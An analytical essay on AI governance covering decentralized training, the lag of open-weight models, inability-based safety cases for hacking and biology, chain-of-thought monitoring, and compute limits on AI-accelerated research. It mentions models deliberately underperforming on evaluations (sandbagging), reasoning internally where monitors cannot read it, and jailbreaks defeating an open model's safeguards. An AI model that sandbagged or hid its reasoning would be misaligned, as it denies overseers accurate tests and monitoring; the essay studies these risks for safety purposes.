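Developers do not have to train a model in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run split among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Splitting a run this way would defeat a rule that counts chips site by site, but it would do little against a rule that counts them by owner, since each site would still be large and belong to a known company.

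Training over the internet is harder to control, because thousands of small data centres or private computers could pool their chips. The main obstacle to training this way is communication between the chips. In ordinary training, chips work on separate examples and then combine their corrections to the model's parameters before the next step. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

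Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. Each exchange of corrections involves sending and receiving 32 bits per parameter, which takes about eight days at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last around 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges by having each computer, or group of computers, train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with the others'. This would shorten the 5,000 years to ten. Sending 4 bits per correction instead of 32 would reduce it to 15 months, and also sending only the most important quarter of the corrections would reduce it to about four months. Nobody has shown that all these savings work together on such a large model. Home computers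 also could not hold a full copy of it, so some projects divide the model among many machines.

Spreading training across groups of computers also wastes compute. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of it. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, training on 10,000 groups would take about six times as much compute as training on one.

By December 2025, Pluralis Research had trained a model with 8 billion parameters over the internet, Prime Intellect had trained one with 10 billion, and Nous Research had trained one with 40 billion. Covenant AI was training one with 72 billion. The largest completed runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

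Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate computers. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each computer can do on its own, even with a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model.

Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to collect an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's computers, about $30 billion, could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

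Distributed computing can still cause problems for a law with a fixed threshold without matching the frontier. Even Folding@home's total is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant AI's network was doing 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second in December 2025, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ in 100 days, nearly four-fifths of that threshold. At 20-fold annual growth, internet training runs would pass 10²⁵ FLOP around the end of 2026 and 10²⁶ in the second half of 2027. Epoch AI thinks such growth could last three to six years.

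These projects recruit openly, so regulators would probably know about them. California's definition of a developer also includes anyone who "initiated the training", which could cover an organiser who owns no chips. But an organiser with little revenue would escape the heaviest duties, and inspecting data centres would not stop thousands of participants in different countries.

### Who gets the capability afterwards

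Even if a government controlled every large training run in its own country, it might not control access to advanced AI for long, because a developer elsewhere may publish the parameters of a comparable model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains why nobody can undo such a release. People can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private computers, where the developer can't monitor them or withdraw the model.

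How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that the lag was longest on tests with private questions, probably because developers can tune their models for questions they can see.

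| What the tests measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, best model (Raschka, December 2026) | about 3 months |
| General ability, best American model (Raschka, December 2026) | about 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI, July 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Various abilities, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
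| Various abilities, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

For most of 2025, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. Its later result matches open-weight models with closed ones released no later than February 2026, so it does not show whether open-weight models will keep up with the burst of progress closed models made that April. All the figures compare public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had equally good models privately for some time, which would make the true lag longer.

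Cyber capabilities are one example of this lag. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that burst that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) without human help. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

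Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but independent evidence supports their concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

Chinese developers built both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so China has stayed within months of the frontier with a tenth of the world's new AI computing power. Export controls may have prevented China from taking the lead, but they haven't stopped it from staying close behind.

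### What a head start is worth

Supporters of compute controls can reply that a few months are valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They could do this only because one company had the capability first and could decide who used it.

The best models also still come from companies with very large clusters. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in December 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Companies with very large clusters have little reason to train over the internet, since training in their own data centres is more efficient.

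Running a model for many people takes a lot of chips too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters, which would let other organisations run it on their own chips.

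A shortage of chips for inference mainly limits harms that need a very large number of copies of a model running at once. It does much less to prevent an attack that only has to succeed once. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full attempt by the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost about $46. The model did not complete the attack, and the network had no active defenders, but the price would not have stopped an attacker from trying again.

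Whoever first reaches a new level of capability will probably need a large, visible concentration of chips. That should remain true for the rest of the decade if Epoch AI is right about training over the internet and if larger training runs keep producing better models. Regulators can control access to any particular capability for a much shorter time. If the compute it needs falls threefold each year, it will fall tenfold in about two years, and an open-weight model with similar abilities may appear within three to ten months. Regulators can therefore use data centres to learn who is likely to have a dangerous capability first, but they need other defences in place before it spreads.

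## Can a developer's safety argument rest on what a model cannot yet do?

One such defence is to test, before release, whether a model can cause a particular serious harm, and to release it only if it cannot. The developer can then argue that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause that harm. This inability argument has the same form as the older constraint arguments, except that the limit is the model's own skill.

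Developers can present such an argument in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it formally in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

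### From a harm to a test

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims only that the model could not cause one under the restrictions placed on it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably would not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on assurances from other AI systems that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these arguments in that order as models improve.

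Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for hacking in detail. Some of them worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their template has these steps:

1. The developer names a harm, specifying an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, someone with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones.
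2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need the same skills. For hacking, these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters.
3. Experiments with people, or expert estimates, turn scores into levels of skill. The developer then has to show that the model does not lift a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
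4. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, which is known as elicitation. They improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on worked examples.
5. After release, the developer watches for new kinds of attack and has a plan for revising the safety case or taking the model offline.

Steps 2 and 4 rely on the method assumption. Testers assume that an attacker would need the skills measured by the proxy tasks, and that nobody will get much better performance from the model than they did. Passing a task shows that the model has the skill, but it may fail because it lacks the skill or because the testers prompted it poorly. Clymer and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

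Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for such errors. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task, modest improvements in prompting will not make it dangerous. They consider the argument from inability potentially very strong when the margin is wide, as it was for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. But they rate its scalability as weak, because an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects inability to be enough for early safety cases but not for later ones.

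By 2026 developers were combining arguments from inability with arguments from safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic relied on safeguards against that harm, but still relied on inability for novel weapons. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whose talent is the limiting factor.

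Inability can also support an argument about a model's motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that a model might work against its developer. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to do much harm unnoticed. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly with scale.

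### Hacking

Until 2026, a developer could plausibly argue that its best model was too weak at hacking to pose a serious risk. Anthropic gave up that argument on 7 April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

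Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

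The sceptics were relying partly on misleading evidence. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, and harder tests that appeared later showed a large gap.

Test scores can also make a capable model look weak. ExploitGym, one of the harder tests, has 898 real flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60 to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test demands. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score. With that maximum, a model that scored 50% would have managed about three-quarters of what was possible, and no model could reach a danger threshold set at 70%.

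Repeated attempts matter as well. AISI has a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model in the comparison failed all ten. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so at p = 0.3 an attacker who tries three times succeeds about two times in three. Ten failures do not prove inability either. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures and no successes.

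The gain in finding flaws is much less clear than the gain in exploiting them. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The security start-up AISLE says small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

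If Epoch AI's doubts are right, older models could already find many serious flaws, and nobody noticed until someone paid for a thorough search. A developer could have argued in 2025 that its model was unable to find such flaws, had every test support that claim, and still been wrong, because better tools and a bigger budget would have changed the result with the same model.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the technology journalist Tom Quinn reported. A developer could not have based a safety argument on that uncertainty, because the evaluation did not show that the model was unable to attack such systems.

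Anthropic replaced its inability argument with a control argument in about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders, has some of those safeguards lifted. The company kept this arrangement for the versions it released in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Clymer and colleagues point out that control works only while the developer keeps the parameters secure, so it cannot be used for open-weight models.

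The template for safety arguments about hacking appeared in November 2024, and the leading example of a model it could not be applied to came 17 months later. The size of the jump also shows how wide a safety margin has to be. If the existing trend would have reached a danger threshold six months after April 2026, Mythos Preview was probably already past it when it was announced. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, even a one-year margin would have been too small.

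### Laboratory skill

In biology, the usual inability argument is that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and find hard to write down. If text cannot teach this skill, a chatbot cannot make a novice dangerous, however much biology it can explain. Scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI in physical research, said that they judge problems by sight, touch and even smell, and that AI could not match this.

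By early 2025 this was nearly the only inability argument left in the field. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so written tests could no longer show that models knew too little. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many such test questions were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the hard ones.

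*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that the non-profit Active Site ran. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, but this one had 153, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked without a teacher or written instructions for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

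The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in research. The results surprised nearly everyone.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
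| Observed | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents expected a capability on paper to carry over into the laboratory, and it mostly did not, so they erred in the opposite direction from most past AI sceptics.

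However, the trial had only nine successes, so it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Other measures pointed to some benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect, but a twofold effect remains plausible.

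How people used the models may explain part of the result. Participants had four hours of training in prompting, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn bench skills by watching.

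Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the conversation records to offer a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Before assembling DNA at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list, a computer task that takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that the rest had failed for lack of manual skill.

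But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%. That may overstate how easy the bench work was, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the rest. Still, wrong advice from the models seems to explain many of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. These newer models also handle badly written questions better.

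The finding will stay valid longer if novices were held back by a lack of manual skill, which will change slowly whatever happens to AI, than if they lacked good advice, which the next model could supply. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI substantially improved novices' results on work done entirely on computers.

Better prompting may matter for models working alone, too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the marking criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A developer who based a safety argument on the 41% would have mistaken a failure to use knowledge for a lack of it.

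The trial's design makes AI look more useful than it would be to a real attacker, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. The trial also tested only novices. METR notes that a trial of whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define.

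### Reasoning in writing

One of the main methods for supervising AI depends on a different kind of inability. Reasoning models write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives people a chance to read a model's reasoning and notice an intention to misbehave. A safety argument based on this monitoring is a control argument in Clymer and colleagues' terms, but it depends on the model being unable to do hard reasoning without writing it down.

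A transformer passes data through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. If a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a problem with 5,000 sequential steps needs at least 50 tokens, with the intermediate results passing through the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states the conclusion that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning is a necessary part of the computation.

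This requirement depends on the method, as the old estimates for chess did. A model that finds a shorter route to the answer needs fewer steps in sequence, just as alpha-beta pruning let chess programs examine fewer positions. A developer could also adopt a design that reasons internally over many steps without producing text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile for this reason, and because training changes could make that reasoning less readable.

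Developers can test whether a model needs written reasoning for hard problems by having it answer at once and recording how hard a problem it can solve. A failure shows only what the model did with that prompt and that training. Models have been solving harder problems this way, which weakens the safety argument. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), published 15 months after Korbak and colleagues made their argument, recent frontier models can do enough without written reasoning to cast doubt on the future of monitoring it. This does not mean that models can now do their hardest work unseen, and long tasks probably still require a lot of writing.

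Developers have more influence over models' need to reason in text than over their skill at hacking or biology, because developers want to keep this limit and can choose designs and training that preserve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports some success in training models so that their written reasoning reveals more about what they will do, including models whose reasoning had become less informative. Nobody yet knows how well these gains survive further training, particularly as models get better at working without text. A developer who relies on readable reasoning therefore has to show that it is still informative in each new model.

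### Testing again

Supporters of inability arguments have a good reply to these objections. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a model will not do something. Clymer and colleagues think that convincing trustworthiness arguments for advanced AI will probably need fundamental research advances, and a developer who has to decide about a release next month cannot wait for those. An inability argument also makes a narrower claim than most of the old constraint arguments, such as Bar-Hillel's "never" about machine translation, because it covers one existing model for a limited time. The developer can test again when a better model or a better tool appears.

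Retesting works best when the tests are quick. METR's article, a personal view by one of the leaders of the Active Site trial, notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The article proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. Staff are harder to find than money, because the trial took four people more than a year but cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading written tests in biology.

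Even with two trials a year, published results would lag behind the newest models. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. With the same delay, the newest published result would always describe models at least six months old and sometimes a year old. Seven months after the paper came out, Anthropic judged that its new model could help people with basic training make known weapons. The two findings concern different models, users and measures of help, so they do not conflict. But anyone who still relied on the trial in September 2026 was relying on evidence about models more than a year old.

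Retesting also helps only if someone can act on the result. METR's proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once it has published a model's parameters. Goemans and colleagues add that developers have strong incentives to choose tests their models fail and to avoid withdrawing a product, and they recommend outside review of the tests. The filters companies now use against requests for help with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, so METR advises companies to develop such safeguards before any test shows they are needed.

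## Will scarce computing power keep AI from speeding up its own research?

Developers need months to run trials and build safeguards, and the faster models improve, the less warning they get. AI companies now use their own models for research, so better models could help produce still better ones. A common reassurance is that a shortage of chips will keep this loop slow. A company could run a huge number of AI researchers, but their ideas would have to be tested, and large tests take a lot of chips. On this view, the extra researchers would end up waiting for chips, progress would speed up a little and then level off, and society would have time to respond. O’Shei (2026) restated the argument in November in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, writing that a team that codes several times faster still needs time on a cluster to find out whether its ideas are any good.

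This argument is meant to rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware.

### A ceiling on speed

Tom Davidson set out the economics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that disputes the reassuring argument. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the formula

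Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is the compute available for research and L is research labour, human or artificial. The number a is the weight on compute, and p measures how well compute and labour substitute for each other. If p is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If p is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1, Y can never exceed a^(1/p).

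The table gives the pace of progress relative to the starting pace, with a = 0.5, K and L both starting at 1, and compute held fixed.

| p | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson quotes a version of the argument in which Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a p of about −0.4. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

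Even the ceiling of 5.7 is not very comforting, because at that pace five years of algorithmic progress would take less than eleven months, at least until new ideas became harder to find. The ceiling also rises in proportion to K. If research compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, as quarterly AI chip sales have, the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 14. The ceiling also depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured well. With p at −0.4, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 56.

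### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate p for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − p). A company that keeps its costs down will choose its compute per employee so that

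compute per employee = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by more than doubling its compute per employee, then σ is above 1, p is positive and there is no ceiling. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and companies bought far more of them per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes p about 0.6.

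Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute, on the assumption that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the company's largest. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

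The data do not show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the ratio is used to calculate how many large experiments a company could run.

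The first model's headline figure is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the model gave a σ of 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling. That ceiling would be about 325 times the starting pace if a is 0.5, but the margin of error also includes values of σ that imply no ceiling.

Even with enough chips, progress could fizzle out because ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the returns to AI research. A value above 1 means that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, and their central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The same paper calls the evidence on a compute bottleneck "mixed".

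### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson thinks that figures from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but the argument about AI applies them to changes by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research might also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

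He also argues that chips are only a means of running experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. One test suggests how much more work AI can get from the same chips. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code, and Tom's Hardware reports that the improvement rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Better use of the chips alone will not speed up laboratories' largest runs 52-fold, since by Dan Fu's figures even perfect software would make those runs only about five times as fast.

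A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. That is a good reply, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements help large models far more than small ones, so researchers could easily miss them in small tests.

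Davidson's range for p, −0.2 to 0, rests mostly on his judgement about the ceiling. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and works back from there to p. He concludes that compute is unlikely to slow progress much until AI labour has grown enormously. The table supports this conclusion for a tenfold increase in labour, where p values of −0.2 and 0 give nearly the same result. At a thousandfold increase, which he still counts as an early stage, the results differ by a factor of three. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware, at 10 to 40%.

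### What companies measured in 2026

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are mainly about labour. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks assigned by staff rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may have come from staff learning which tasks to give the agents. The agents' performance was very uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference.

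In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, a rough estimate is that the agents multiply labour by 1.7.

Ryan Greenblatt's formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* turns labour into progress:

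progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This corresponds to a p of 0, so progress has no ceiling, but extra labour still brings diminishing gains. With compute fixed, 1.7 times the labour gives only about 1.3 times the progress. Speeding up one part of the work helps even less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

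To measure AI progress at Anthropic, METR examined internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

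METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but growth in research compute may explain part of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more chips as they become more productive. If Anthropic increased research compute in step with AI's contribution to labour, AI accounts for only 55% of the combined gain under Greenblatt's formula. Applied to METR's 80%, this makes AI's share 44% of the acceleration. The exact split is uncertain because Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but the argument weakens any claim that Anthropic has already overcome a shortage of chips with labour alone.

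The split also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for progress at twice the earlier rate if the cause is plausibly AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

Decrypt reported that, as of October, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index was still rising at a steady rate, and people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Either a shortage of compute or weaker agents could produce that pattern. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google gained less because its models were substantially worse at coding and research. In late November, according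 to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an index, but the October reading may have come too early to show the change.

Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's result. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said its dates had hardly moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance by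 then.

These forecasts are judgements and extrapolations, and METR's assessment was the largest single influence on them, so they do not count as separate evidence of a speed-up. Several of the methods extend recent trends, and it is hard to tell where a ceiling is from a trend measured well below it.

### How to tell whether chips are the limit

The argument that scarce computing power will prevent a speed-up assumes that AI systems doing research will test ideas much as people do now, with about as many large experiments for each improvement. Past cases give reasons both to doubt this and to take it seriously. Alpha-beta pruning cut the work of a chess search up to 30,000-fold, and people found it by thinking, so human thought replaced a great deal of computing. In computer vision, however, researchers had backpropagation by 1986 but could not get computers to recognise ordinary photographs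 well until they had much faster chips and far more labelled pictures. More researchers in 1990 might have found a method that needed less computing power and data, but the many who tried did not.

The progress seen so far is too small to distinguish these possibilities. With research compute fixed, a 1.9-fold speed-up would take about 3.6 times the labour if p is 0 and 4.5 times if p is −0.4, and nobody can measure the labour of thousands of agents precisely enough to tell those apart. If p is −1, it would take 19 times the labour, because 1.9 is close to the maximum speed-up possible at that value. So only the most pessimistic values of p look doubtful so far, and even those could be correct if research compute also grew.

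Larger increases in AI labour would be more revealing. Suppose a company holds research compute steady while its useful AI labour grows tenfold, and then tenfold again. Progress would speed up 3.2-fold each time if p is 0, but 2.4-fold and then only 1.6-fold if p is −0.4. Shrinking gains, along with longer waits for chips, would be good evidence that scarce compute was limiting progress. Shrinking gains alone would not be enough, since they could also mean that the easy ideas were running out.

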